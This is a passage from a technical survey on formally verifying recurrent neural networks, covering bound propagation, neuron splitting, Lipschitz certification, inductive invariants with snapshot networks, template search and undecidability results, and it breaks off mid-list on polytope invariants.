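DeepPrism's certification rate fell by 30 percentage points when the number of time steps rose from four to seven, a larger drop than adding two layers caused. Prover's rate fell to less than a third of its earlier value. Wider networks were easier to certify, as in POPQORN's results, but DeepPrism took about 3.5 times as long with 128 units as with 32. Each row is a separately trained network, so the wider ones may have been easier to certify because they separate the digits by a larger margin.

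DeepPrism's advantage was much smaller on speech. On Google Speech Commands, a dataset of single spoken words, it certified 46% against Prover's 44% at the quietest noise level, and both certified 3% at the loudest. The gap also shrank on MNIST when both tools combined several planes per product. Dividing the rectangle more finely helped more at large perturbations. For a two-layer network at a radius of 0.020, DeepPrism certified 20% with four triangles, 54% with four smaller rectangles and 64% with sixteen. Using sixteen rectangles took nearly twice as long as using four.

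### Splitting neurons whose range crosses zero

A verifier can also reduce the error by splitting the query into cases. In the two-unit example above, the error came from p₁, whose input x₁ ranged from −1 to 1. If x₁ is at most 0, p₁ is exactly 0, and if x₁ is at least 0, p₁ equals x₁. The output is at most 3 in both cases, which is below 3.2, so one split completes the proof.

Lin and Hong apply such splits to recurrent networks. Their method first computes bounds as POPQORN does. If these fail to prove the property, it chooses a neuron whose range at some time step crosses zero, splits that range at zero, and recomputes the bounds for all later steps in both cases. Each case has to pass. If one fails, the method splits another neuron. It returns "unknown" if it reaches a fixed limit before proving the property.

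Splitting every candidate would bring back the exponential growth of exact methods, so Lin and Hong split only a few. They score each candidate with a gradient-based version of SHAP, which estimates how much each hidden value contributes to the correct label's score. They keep the five highest-scoring neurons whose ranges cross zero, and split the earliest first because its effect carries through more steps. Fully splitting all five takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 divisions, their stated limit.

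The score measures a neuron's influence on the output but not the size of its gap, so the method may split a neuron with little error to remove. Zhang and Xu's score has the opposite weakness because it is based only on the range. Lin and Hong measure how long the SHAP scores take to compute, but they do not compare the scores with a simpler rule, such as choosing the neuron with the largest gap.

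Their experiments used the first 50 samples of each dataset in every setting. For each sample, they raised the radius from 0.005 towards 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until the method without splitting failed, then tried splitting at that radius. They call a sample recovered if splitting certified it. The table shows the results for ReLU networks on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, which they reshaped into sequences. Each entry gives the number of samples recovered out of those that had failed.

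| Steps | 16 units | 32 units | 64 units | 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| 12 | 16 of 47 | 20 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| 24 | 16 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| 32 | 18 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Across all four widths, splitting recovered 60% of the failed samples at 8 steps and 26% at 32. Lin and Hong attribute the fall to the fixed number of splits, which removes a smaller share of the error in a longer sequence. The smallest network has 8 × 16 = 128 neurons over all its steps, so five neurons are 4% of the total. The largest has 32 × 128 = 4,096, so five neurons are 0.1%.

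Width alone had no consistent effect. At 8 steps, the count rose from 24 with 16 units to 33 with 32 units, then fell to 25 with 128. At 32 steps, it only fell as width increased. Lin and Hong suggest that extra units can help by improving the network's margins, but that they also add neurons that cross zero, which eventually outweighs the benefit. The count dropped steeply with length only in the wider networks. With 16 units, it was slightly higher for the longest sequences than for those of 12 or 24 steps.

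On MNIST pen strokes of 30 to 45 steps, every sample failed verification without splitting. Splitting recovered 58 of 200 samples for ReLU networks at 30 steps and 25 of 200 at 45. Tanh networks often did better than ReLU networks when narrow and worse when wide. For tanh networks with 128 units, splitting recovered 3 of 50 samples at 30 steps and none at 35 or 40.

The counts are a limited measure of the benefit of splitting. A recovered sample passes at one radius where it previously failed, but with splitting it might also pass at a much larger radius, or at no larger one. With 50 samples and randomness in the SHAP scores, a difference of three or four samples could also be due to chance. Lin and Hong say that repeating the tests on several trained networks would give a better estimate.

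They also tried small LSTMs on MNIST. There, the method splits a sigmoid or tanh at the point that leaves the smallest total area between the bounding lines and the curve, because splitting at zero does not make the bounds exact for these functions.

| Steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
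| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Lin and Hong report that recovery peaks at around eight units and tapers off for the widest model, which fits the raw counts better than the proportions. At one step, fewer of the wider networks' samples failed, and the share of failures recovered rose with width from 25% to 88%. Recovery declines more clearly as the number of steps grows, and each added step brings another set of gates to approximate. Over all widths, splitting recovered 64% of failures at two steps and 21% at seven.

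Splitting always took longer than computing the bounds once. It took longer for tanh than for ReLU because a tanh neuron still needs new lines in each case. Raising the limit on splits could recover more samples, but the number of cases can double with each extra split.

### Bounding sensitivity instead of proving a property

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) certifies a single number for the whole network, a Lipschitz constant L. The output changes by at most L times the size of the change in the input. If L is 2 and the output is 0.1 away from a forbidden value, any input change smaller than 0.05 is safe. The method unrolls the network over a fixed number of time steps and uses the fact that the slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1. It finds an upper bound on L by semidefinite programming, a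 type of optimisation over matrices that standard solvers handle efficiently.

The bound also covers errors in the initial stored values. Many methods assume these values are known exactly, but a controller that often restarts its model may begin each run with a wrong estimate.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested the method on 100 small networks that predict water levels in three connected tanks. They compared each bound with the largest sensitivity that a gradient search could find. The bound was less than 1% higher for one-step sequences and about 30% higher for long ones, up to 100 steps. The search may have missed the worst case, so the bound for long sequences is at most about 30% above the true maximum.

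The looseness levelled off instead of growing with every step, which is consistent with the recursion when |h| is below 1. Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained their networks so that the spectral norm of H, the largest factor by which H can lengthen a list of stored values, was below 1, which makes old disturbances fade. Without such a stability condition, the sensitivity itself can grow without limit as the horizon lengthens, and then no single L would hold for every horizon.

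Because L has to cover the most sensitive input anywhere, it can greatly overstate the risk at an input where the network's output barely changes. Restricting inputs to the range −1 to 1 lowered the bound by only 1.1% on average. A small enough L can prove a robustness property, but if L is too large, the query is inconclusive and the method provides no counterexample.

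## Inductive invariants in place of unrolling

Unrolling and bound propagation work through a sequence one time step at a time, so their computation or their error usually grows with the horizon. Jacoby and colleagues instead look for one statement about the memory that holds at every step. Given that the stored value entering step t is at most 3(t − 1), for example, a verifier can check what a single step does to any such value, so it needs only one copy of the network for any horizon.

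### Invariants of loops

The method comes from proofs about computer programs with loops. A loop repeats the same instructions, and its variables keep their values from one pass to the next. The one-unit network v(t) = max(0, v(t−1) + x(t)) is a loop. Its total starts at zero, and each pass reads a number, adds it to the total, and resets the total to zero if it has become negative. Unrolling the network corresponds to writing out the instructions again for every pass.

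An inductive invariant is a statement about the stored values that meets two conditions:

1. It holds at the start.
2. If it holds before a step, it also holds after that step, for every allowed input.

Together, the conditions guarantee that the statement holds at every step, however many there are. The second condition concerns only one step, and its proof may assume only that the statement holds at earlier steps.

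An invariant can meet both conditions and still not be useful, because it may not imply the property to be proved. Shoham (2018), in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants*, makes this implication a third condition in the definition. Jacoby and colleagues instead check it separately. An invariant is called strong if it passes this check and weak if it fails.

### Building the snapshot network

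Jacoby and colleagues call their single copy the snapshot network and build it as follows:

1. Replace each memory unit with an ordinary input that feeds the same neurons with the same weights.
2. Add an input t for the time step.
3. Require the original inputs to satisfy their original condition, t to lie between 1 and T, and the memory inputs to satisfy the invariant at time t.
4. Keep the original output condition.

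For the one-unit network, this gives a single neuron, v = max(0, m + x), where m is the memory input. The time input t is not connected to any neuron and appears only in the limit on m.

This works directly when the same condition applies at every step, such as "each input lies between −3 and 3". Jacoby and colleagues note that the conditions can also change linearly with time, as in "the input lies between 4t and 5t", or apply to a single step. A condition that relates inputs from different steps, such as "the input never changes by more than 0.1 from one step to the next", cannot be used without modification, because the snapshot contains only one step's input.

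### The two checks on the one-unit network

The query from the first section has inputs between −3 and 3, a horizon of five steps, and a forbidden output of 16 or more. The proposed invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1).

At step 1, the memory is 0 and the limit is 3 × 0 = 0, so the invariant holds. If it holds at some step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. That value becomes the memory at step t + 1, where the limit is 3((t + 1) − 1) = 3t, so the invariant holds there too. A feed-forward verifier can check this second part automatically by searching the snapshot network for allowed values of x, m and t that give v > 3t. It finds none, which completes the proof.

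The property check uses the same network and the same limits on the inputs, but searches for v ≥ 16. The largest memory value the invariant allows is 3 × 4 = 12, at t = 5. Adding an input of 3 gives 15, so the property holds.

Both checks are ordinary feed-forward queries, so any verifier that handles ReLUs and linear conditions can answer them. Jacoby and colleagues use one called Marabou.

### Why only proofs carry over

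A proof that the snapshot network has no violation also covers the recurrent network. If the recurrent network produced a forbidden output at step s, the input and memory values at that step, with t = s, would be allowed inputs to the snapshot, because the invariant holds at every step. The snapshot has the same weights, so it would produce the same forbidden output, which contradicts the proof.

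The reverse does not follow, because the snapshot is an over-approximation. The looser limit m ≤ 4(t − 1), for example, allows a memory of 16 at step 5, which the recurrent network never reaches, and an input of 3 then gives 19. The violation also consists of a single step, without the earlier inputs that would lead to it, so nobody can replay it on the recurrent network to find out whether it is real. (The verifier also treats t as a real number, so a violation could even occur at t = 2.5, which is not a step at all.)

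*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also focuses mainly on unreachable memory, and argues that precision depends more on identifying the feasible memory states than on tightening bounds. Its method, RNN-ProVe, samples memory states by running the trained network and uses a learned classifier to predict which states are feasible. It then estimates how often undesired behaviour occurs in those states. This gives a statistical guarantee with bounded error, which, unlike a sound proof, cannot rule out a rare violation.

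### True, inductive and strong

Four statements about the one-unit network show how these notions differ. The last column shows whether each statement, if assumed, implies that the output stays below 16.

| Statement | True for steps 1 to 5 | Inductive | Implies the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| m ≤ 2(t − 1) | No | No | Yes |
| m ≤ 12 | Yes | No | Yes |
| m ≤ 3(t − 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| m ≤ 4(t − 1) | Yes | Yes | No |

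The statement m ≤ 2(t − 1) is false because a first input of 3 puts 3 into the memory at step 2, where the limit is 2.

The statement m ≤ 12 is true for all five steps, but it is not inductive. It allows a memory of 12 at step 2, which the recurrent network cannot reach that early, and an input of 3 would then raise the memory to 15 at step 3. To prove m ≤ 12, we first prove the stronger statement m ≤ 3(t − 1), since 3(t − 1) is at most 12 up to step 5. In program verification, a true statement often needs a stronger one before induction works.

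The statement m ≤ 4(t − 1) passes the invariant check because 4(t − 1) + 3 is less than 4t. However, it is too weak to prove this property because it allows an output of 19. It would be strong enough if the property only forbade outputs of 20 or more.

### Searching for the slope

So far, the invariant has come from knowing how the network works. To find one automatically, Jacoby and colleagues fix its form in advance and search only for the numbers in it. Such a fixed form is a template. Theirs is a pair of straight lines for each memory unit:

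α_l · (t − 1) ≤ m ≤ α_u · (t − 1)

The limits use t − 1 because the memory entering step t holds the value computed at step t − 1, so both are zero at the first step. With one memory unit, the task is to find the two slopes, α_l and α_u. The searches are symmetrical, so the search for the upper slope shows how both work.

The binary search starts with a wide range of slopes and tries the middle one. If the invariant check fails, the limit is too tight, so the search continues among the larger slopes. If the invariant check succeeds but the property check fails, the limit is too loose, so the search continues among the smaller ones. If both succeed, the property holds and the search stops.

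For the one-unit network, the invariant check succeeds for every slope of at least 3. The property check succeeds only if 4α_u + 3 is below 16, so the slope must be less than 3.25. The search starts from the range −10 to 10 and proceeds as follows.

| Slope tried | Invariant check | Largest output allowed | Next range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fails | – | 0 to 10 |
| 5 | Succeeds | 23 | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | Fails | – | 2.5 to 5 |
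| 3.75 | Succeeds | 18 | 2.5 to 3.75 |
| 3.125 | Succeeds | 15.5 | Property proved |

Any slope from 3, the tightest, up to 3.25 would do, so the search did not have to find 3 exactly. If the forbidden output were 15.1 instead of 16, the slope would have to be less than 3.025, and the search would take longer to find one in that narrower range.

If no slope passes both checks, the range keeps shrinking until its width falls below a small constant ε. The search then stops, because the best slope is known to within ε and is still too weak. With ε = 0.01 and a starting width of 20, this takes 11 rounds. The search fails if the forbidden output is 15 or more, because five inputs of 3 do reach 15. It can also fail on a true property that needs a different kind of invariant, so a failed search does not prove that the property is false.

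Binary search requires that if one slope passes the invariant check, all larger slopes pass too. This holds for the one-unit network, but when a layer has several memory units, loosening the limit on one can invalidate the limit on another.

### Properties that a linear template cannot prove

Two small changes to the recurrent weight show where straight lines fail. First, let the unit keep only half of its stored value:

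v(t) = max(0, 0.5 · v(t−1) + x(t))

With inputs of at most 3, the value can rise to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, but it never reaches 6, so the output stays below 7 for any number of steps. The template's slope must be at least 3, because the first input can put 3 into the memory. A slope of 3 passes the invariant check, but at step 4 it allows a memory of 9 and hence an output of 7.5, so the template can prove the property for three steps but not for four.

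The constant limit m ≤ 6 proves it for every horizon. The memory starts at 0, and half of 6, plus 3, is 6, so no step can push it past the limit. This limit is simpler than a sloping line, but the template excludes it because both of the template's lines must be zero at step 1. Adding a constant term to the template would allow it and keep the formula linear, but the search would have to find two numbers for each limit.

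With a recurrent weight of 1.2 instead of 0.5, no slope α, however large, passes the invariant check once the horizon reaches seven steps. The template allows a memory of 5α at step 6, so the next value can be as large as 1.2 × 5α + 3 = 6α + 3, but the limit at step 7 is only 6α. The real values are finite at every step, but they grow exponentially. The curve m ≤ 15(1.2^(t−1) − 1) is a tight inductive invariant, since it gives 0 at step 1 and 3 at step 2.

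A feed-forward verifier generally cannot check that curve directly, because t appears in the exponent. Jacoby and colleagues chose linear templates mainly because most feed-forward verifiers can already handle linear conditions. Their construction would also work with other templates if a verifier could answer the resulting queries. In their experiments on speaker recognition, linear templates were enough to prove about two-thirds of the properties.

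### What the method gains and gives up

The snapshot network has the same size for every horizon. Unrolling a network with 16 memory units over 100 steps adds 99 × 16 = 1,584 nodes, by the count in the section on unrolling. The snapshot network replaces the 16 memory units with 16 memory inputs and adds only one node, the time input. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 changes only the number T in the condition on t. The search needs two queries for most slopes it tries, but a dozen rounds on a small network can take much less time than one query on a very large one.

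Unlike unrolling with a complete verifier, the method is incomplete. It can end without an answer, and it never confirms a counterexample. Its queries don't grow with T, but they can still be hard if the network is large.

The snapshot method also needs an invariant, which a person or a tool must supply. *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* (2017), by the program verification researcher David Monniaux, notes that the set of all states a safe program can reach is an inductive invariant. This set is the tightest invariant possible, but it is usually far too complex to write down, so practical tools search among simpler sets.

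### Why no general method finds invariants

Even a safe program may have no simple inductive invariant that proves it safe. Shoham gives an example that uses only addition, subtraction and comparison. The program reads a positive whole number x. One loop adds x to a variable y₁ x times, so y₁ ends at x². Another adds x to y₂ 2x times, so y₂ ends at 2x². The property to verify is that y₂ = 2y₁ at the end, which is always true.

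No invariant built from linear inequalities can prove it, even if the formula combines several groups of inequalities with "or". When the first loop ends, the invariant must allow every pair (x, x²). Infinitely many of these pairs have even x, but the formula has only finitely many groups, so two such pairs, say (2, 4) and (4, 16), must satisfy the same group. Because the inequalities are linear, the point halfway between the two pairs, x = 3 and y₁ = 10, also satisfies that group. From there, the second loop adds 3 six times and ends with y₂ = 18, although 2y₁ is 20, so the invariant allows a state that leads to a violation.

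No algorithm can always tell whether a suitable invariant exists. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, 2026) proves this for programs with linear arithmetic and as few as six numerical variables. A polyhedral invariant gives each program location a finite list of linear inequalities that must all hold there. The proof starts from a two-counter machine, like the one in the undecidability proof for state-space models, and builds a safe program around it whose extra variables move along a parabola. If the machine stops, the program visits finitely many points, and a polyhedral invariant exists. If it runs forever, any polyhedron containing the points must extend without limit along some straight line. That line eventually falls below the parabola, where the invariant includes states that lead to a violation. An algorithm that decided whether an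 invariant exists would therefore also decide whether the machine stops, which no algorithm can do for every machine.

Checking every possible polyhedral invariant in turn would find a suitable one if it existed, but would never end otherwise. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for simple linear loops, it is decidable whether a suitable invariant exists among unions of polyhedra. A recurrent ReLU layer is not such a loop, because each ReLU switches between two cases at zero.

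Fixing a template also makes the question decidable in many cases, according to Monniaux. Only a few numbers then remain unknown, and the condition that they give a suitable invariant becomes a formula that an algorithm can solve. The general algorithms are too slow in practice, so tools use faster methods, such as the binary search above.

These theorems concern programs with no limit on the number of steps. When the number of steps is fixed, the difficulty is instead finding a suitable invariant with less computation than unrolling requires.

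### Searching without a template

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, look for invariants without fixing their form. They verify recurrent networks that control a simulated system, and some of the properties they check must hold forever. Their method runs two searches side by side.

One search starts from the possible initial states and repeatedly computes which states can follow. If a step adds no new states, the states found so far form the smallest inductive invariant. The other starts from every conceivable state and computes which states remain possible after one step, two steps and so on. Once all the remaining states satisfy the property, every later step is safe too, and the method has already checked the earlier steps.

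The unit with recurrent weight 0.5 shows why both are useful. Starting from zero, the largest reachable value keeps rising, to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, so the first search never ends. Starting from a range of 0 to 100, the upper end falls to 53, 29.5, 17.75, 11.9, 8.9, 7.5 and 6.7. After seven steps it is below 7, which proves the property for every horizon.

Hosseini and colleagues describe these sets exactly with mixed-integer constraints, and the number of variables grows with each step, as it does in unrolling. The encoding therefore doesn't keep the snapshot network's fixed size. Their method stops after a set number of steps if neither search succeeds. They write that finding invariants in practice "is not straightforward".

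They tested the method on a cart that must balance a pole, using a piecewise-linear model of its motion. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, they proved that the pole stays within each of four angle limits forever, taking under 12 seconds per limit. For a network with one layer of 32 units, they proved the π/40 limit in 41 seconds, but their attempt to prove the π/30 limit timed out after 10,000 seconds, even though a pole that stays within π/40 also stays within π/30.

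## Why strong invariants are hard to find in larger networks

With one memory unit, binary search either finds a linear limit that proves the property or shows that no linear limit can. With more units and layers, the limits depend on one another, and even the tightest ones can lie far above the values the network actually reaches. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), which deals with systems in general, attributes the complexity of invariants mainly to the requirement that an invariant remain true after every possible step of the entire system.

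### Stacked recurrent layers

In an appendix, Jacoby and colleagues put a second recurrent layer on top of the one-unit network:

v₁(t) = max(0, v₁(t−1) + x(t))

v₂(t) = max(0, v₂(t−1) + v₁(t))

The inputs lie between −3 and 3, the horizon is five steps, and the forbidden output is 60 or more. Over the five steps, the first layer reaches at most 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. The second layer reaches at most the sum of these, 45, which is below 60, so the property holds.

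To prove it, Jacoby and colleagues propose the limits m₁ ≤ 3(t − 1) and m₂ ≤ 9(t − 1) on the two stored values. The second limit holds for all five steps and would be strong enough, since it allows a memory of 36 at step 5, and adding 15 from the first layer gives 51. But it is not inductive. At step 4 it allows a memory of 27, although the real memory is at most 18, and the first layer can add 12. That makes 39, which exceeds the limit of 36 at step 5. Their argument for the slope of 9 adds up the first layer's outputs over the whole sequence, but an inductive check covers a single step and can use only the limits on the stored values.

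The limit on m₂ has to rise by at least 3t to hold after step t, because the first layer can add that much. Step 5 is the last step, so the limit does not have to hold after it, and the largest addition that matters is 12, at step 4. A straight line rises by the same amount at every step, so its slope must be at least 12. A slope of 12 is inductive, but it allows a memory of 48 at step 5 and an output of 63. No invariant in the linear template can therefore prove that the output stays below 60, even though the real maximum is 45. Adding a constant to the line does not help, because it cancels from both sides of the check.

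The table extends the example to more layers and a longer horizon. Each bound is the largest output that the tightest inductive slopes allow.

| Recurrent layers | Real maximum, 5 steps | Linear bound, 5 steps | Real maximum, 20 steps | Linear bound, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 45 | 63 | 630 | 1,143 |
| 3 | 105 | 255 | 4,620 | 21,720 |
| 4 | 210 | 1,023 | 26,565 | 412,683 |

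The bounds get looser with each layer because a layer's slope must cover every value allowed by the limits on the layer below. At step 4, the second layer outputs at most 30, but its limits allow 48, so the third layer needs a slope of 48. The fourth layer then needs a slope of 192. With T steps, each added layer multiplies the slope by T − 1. For a fixed number of layers k, the ratio of the bound to the true maximum approaches k! (1 × 2 × … × k) as T grows, which is 2 for two layers and 24 for four.

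These figures assume that the limits have to hold through steps 1 to 4. Jacoby and colleagues' condition also includes the last step, which raises the second layer's slope to 15 and the four bounds at step 5 to 15, 75, 375 and 1,875. The example is also a bad case, since every weight is 1 and no layer's memory fades. In a network whose memory fades, the limits would not have to rise so steeply.

### Searching layer by layer

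Jacoby and colleagues' algorithm for stacked layers, with one memory unit in each, works as follows:

1. Give every layer a very loose upper slope and check that it is inductive, using the limits already proved for the layers below. Stop if the check fails.
2. Try to prove the property with the current limits. If this succeeds, the search is over.
3. Otherwise, go through the layers from the bottom up. In each, try the slope halfway between the tightest one known to work and the highest one known to fail, and keep it if it is inductive.
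4. Return to step 2. Give up when no layer's range is wider than a small constant ε.

They write that accurate invariants for one layer are "crucial" for proving those of the next. In the two-layer example, while the first layer's slope is 5, its output at step 4 can be as large as 5 × 3 + 3 = 18, so the second layer's slope must be at least 18. Once the first slope has fallen to 3, a second slope of 12 is enough. But the algorithm never retries a slope below one that has failed. If it tries 15 too early, it permanently rules out everything from 12 to 15 and finishes with a looser limit than necessary.

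The starting slopes have a related problem. The algorithm sets them to 2M for the first recurrent layer and 3M for the second, where M is a large constant. In the two-layer example, the first layer's output at step 3 can exceed 4M, while the second layer's limit rises by only 3M. The check fails however large M is, so the algorithm as printed stops before it starts searching. One easy repair is to tighten each layer's limit before choosing a starting slope for the next.

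### Units that feed each other

A layer with several memory units adds a further difficulty, because H can connect every unit to every other. To check the limit on one unit, a verifier has to use the limits on all the units that feed it. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of two units:

p(t) = max(0, p(t−1) + q(t−1) − x(t))

q(t) = max(0, q(t−1) − p(t−1) + x(t))

The inputs again lie between −3 and 3, the horizon is three steps, and the limits must hold at steps 1 to 3. Both lower limits are 0. If the upper slopes are 8 for p and 0 for q, the limit on p passes its check because 8(t − 1) + 3 is less than 8t. The limit on q fails because a first input of 3 makes q equal to 3, which is above its upper limit of 0.

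Jacoby and colleagues then raise the slope for q to 2 and report that this breaks the limit on p. Recomputing the example gives a different result, because at step 3 p can reach at most 16 + 4 + 3 = 23, which is below its limit of 24. A slope of 2 is also too small for q itself, which needs at least 3. With a slope of 3 for q, the limit on p does break, because p can reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25. Raising the slope for p to 9 fixes this, since p can then reach 18 + 6 + 3 = 27, which equals its new limit. The search therefore has to change both slopes, even though the problem arose in only one of them.

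The resulting invariant is loose because it limits p and q separately. Their sum entering step 3 is at most 6, but the separate limits of 18 and 6 allow a sum of 24. The limits therefore allow p to reach 27 at that step, three times its true maximum of 9.

### Solving for all slopes at once

Instead of searching for one slope at a time, Jacoby and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program in which all the slopes are unknowns. In the example, the program would have two conditions that matter:

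α_q ≥ 3

α_p ≥ 2α_q + 3

The second is the check on p at step 3. The solver finds the slopes with the smallest total, which are 3 and 9. In general, it minimises the sum of the upper slopes minus the sum of the lower ones, which tends to give narrow ranges. If no slopes satisfy all the conditions, it reports that no invariant of this form exists.

The program must include conditions for every time step. A layer with n memory units has 2n slopes, and each slope needs a condition at each of T steps. A layer of eight units over 20 steps therefore has 16 slopes and 320 conditions, before counting the variables that record whether each ReLU is on or off. The program grows with the number of time steps, as an unrolled network does. But each program covers only one layer, and Jacoby and colleagues report that solving these programs was never the bottleneck. Checking candidate invariants with the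 underlying feed-forward verifier took 85% of the running time. However, their layers had at most eight memory units, so this is weak evidence about wide layers.

For long horizons, they suggest including only some of the time steps, checking the resulting slopes with the verifier, and adding conditions if the check fails. They also describe a search without a solver, which changes one slope at a time, at random or by a rule of thumb. In their experiments, each change took less computation, but the search needed more changes.

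If the invariant is too weak to prove the property, the method runs the program again and requires each slope to be tighter by at least a small amount. This can help if the first solution did not have the smallest possible total. If it did, no other solution can be tighter in every slope, because its total would be smaller still. Any further gain would have to come from tightening some limits and loosening others.

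### Relations that separate limits lose

Separate limits on p and q form a box, which contains every combination of an allowed p with an allowed q. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* identifies this as a source of false alarms, because many of these combinations cannot arise from any real sequence of inputs. The extra combinations can prevent any box from being an invariant, even for a network whose memory fades quickly.

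Consider an invented layer of two units with no activation function:

p(t) = 0.636 · p(t−1) − 0.636 · q(t−1)

q(t) = 0.636 · p(t−1) + 0.636 · q(t−1)

Each step rotates the point (p, q) by 45 degrees around zero and moves it 10% closer to zero. Every disc centred on zero is therefore an invariant, but the box in which p and q both lie between −1 and 1 is not. Its corners are 1.41 from zero, and one step moves them onto the axes at a distance of 1.27, outside the box. A box that contains the new points has to extend to 1.27 along each axis, and the next has to extend to 1.62. After ten steps the box extends to 11.2, although every point that started in the original box is then within 0.5 of zero.

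Changing the shape or position of the box does not help. After one step, the range of each unit is 0.636 times the sum of the two old ranges, so the new ranges add up to 1.27 times the old total, and at least one of them must have grown.

Limits that rise with time can absorb some of this growth, but only for a few steps. Suppose each unit also receives an input between −1 and 1 at every step, and that both stored values lie between −α(t − 1) and α(t − 1). Let s be the sum of the absolute weights in one row of H, which is 1.27 here. The limits survive step t if

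s · α(t − 1) + 1 ≤ αt

This requires t − s(t − 1) to be positive, so t must be less than s/(s − 1), or about 4.7. A slope of 5.51 works for steps 1 to 4, but it allows values up to 22 at step 5, when the actual values are at most 4.9. No slope works for step 5, so the linear template has no invariant for a horizon of six steps or more, even though the actual values always stay within 14.2 of zero.

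In wider layers, the template can fail sooner. Suppose a layer has n units, the vector of stored values again shrinks in length by 10% at each step, and H spreads every value evenly over all the units. Each weight then has absolute value 0.9/√n, so s is 0.9√n. With four units, s is 1.8 and every slope fails by step 3. With 16 units, s is 3.6 and every slope fails by step 2. The memory fades at the same rate in all these layers, but a box does not account for cancellation between positive and negative weights.

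ReLU layers can behave the same way. Since z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z), a pair of ReLUs can reproduce each unit in these examples, and limits on the four ReLUs grow by the same factor of 1.27.

Losing relations between stored values is a separate problem from losing relations within one step, which the snapshot network keeps. An example from Hosseini and colleagues shows the difference. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 feed a layer without memory, and a recurrent unit z adds the difference of its outputs to its stored value:

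y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

z(t) = max(0, z(t−1) + y₁ − y₂)

The value of z stays at 0 because y₁ is never larger than y₂, but separate limits on y₁ and y₂ would allow z to rise by 1 at each step. A complete feed-forward verifier treats the whole step exactly, so it would detect this relation and confirm the invariant z ≤ 0. If y₁ and y₂ were stored values instead, the verifier would have only their separate limits.

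### Larger templates

A template can include limits on combinations of units as well as on single ones. For the two-unit layer that turns by 45 degrees and receives inputs between −1 and 1, the following limits are enough:

−12 ≤ p, q ≤ 12

−17.28 ≤ p + q, p − q ≤ 17.28

These eight inequalities describe an octagon. After one step, p is at most 0.636 × 17.28 + 1, which is just below 12, and p + q is at most 1.273 × 12 + 2, which is just below 17.28. The other checks give the same numbers, so the invariant holds for every horizon, whereas limits on p and q alone fail after a few steps.

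The number of inequalities needed depends on how slowly the memory fades. For two units without inputs, a regular seven-sided polygon is always an invariant if the values shrink by 10% per step, whatever the angle of rotation. If they shrink by 1%, this takes 23 sides, and if they shrink by 0.1%, it takes 71. The more slowly the values shrink, the closer the polygon must be to a circle, because otherwise the rotation can carry its corners outside it.

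With more units, the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

| Limits on | Inequalities for n units | 2 units | 8 units | 16 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | 2n | 4 | 16 | 32 | 200 |
| Single units, and sums and differences of two | 2n² | 8 | 128 | 512 | 20,000 |
| All combinations with weights −1, 0 or 1 | 3ⁿ − 1 | 8 | 6,560 | 43 million | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

Each inequality in an invariant contains a constant that must be found, and each needs its own inductive check. For a layer of 16 units, testing one candidate invariant takes up to 512 queries if it includes limits on pairs of units, compared with 32 if it only limits individual units, although every query uses the same single-step network.

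Even then, limits on pairs may not be enough. In the evenly connected layer with 16 units, the sum of two units after a step combines eight old values, each with a weight of 0.45 or −0.45. If the template limits every sum and difference to r, each old value can be as large as r/2, so the new sum can reach 8 × 0.45 × r/2 = 1.8r. So no invariant with equal limits on all pairs exists, even without inputs. A ball would be an invariant here, and a single quadratic inequality describes it. A general ellipsoid centred on zero takes n(n + 1)/2 coefficients, or 136 for 16 units. But most feed-forward verifiers accept only linear conditions.

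Letting the slope change over time also enlarges the template. In the example with two stacked layers, the limit on the second layer can rise by 6 at each of the first two steps and by 12 at each of the next two. This limit is inductive because the first layer adds at most 3, 6, 9 and 12 in those steps. It keeps the memory to at most 36 at step 5 and the output to at most 51, which proves the property that no single slope could prove. With a separate limit for every step, the second layer's bound would be exactly 45, but the search would have to find T limits per unit, and the work would grow with the horizon as it does in bound propagation.

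### Polytope invariants

In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020), Zhang, Shinn and colleagues take the combinations from the sets of values that the network produces, instead of choosing them in advance. They trained a network with seven memory units on a task from neuroscience, in which a person watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right. At each step, the network receives a noisy number that stands for the motion and a signal that marks when to answer. A sequence has 110 steps, with 10 before the dots appear, 50 while they move and 50 for the answer. The main property they check is that the network answers correctly whenever all the motion values lie in a given range on one side of zero.

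Their basic method tracks the reachable values exactly, as a collection of polytopes. A polytope is a bounded region with flat faces, so a finite list of linear inequalities describes it. At each step, the ReLUs cut a polytope into pieces, and each piece becomes a new polytope, so the collection can grow exponentially. To avoid tracking a polytope P any further, Zhang and colleagues try to enlarge it into an invariant:

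1. Compute the image of P, which is the set of all values that can follow it after one step.
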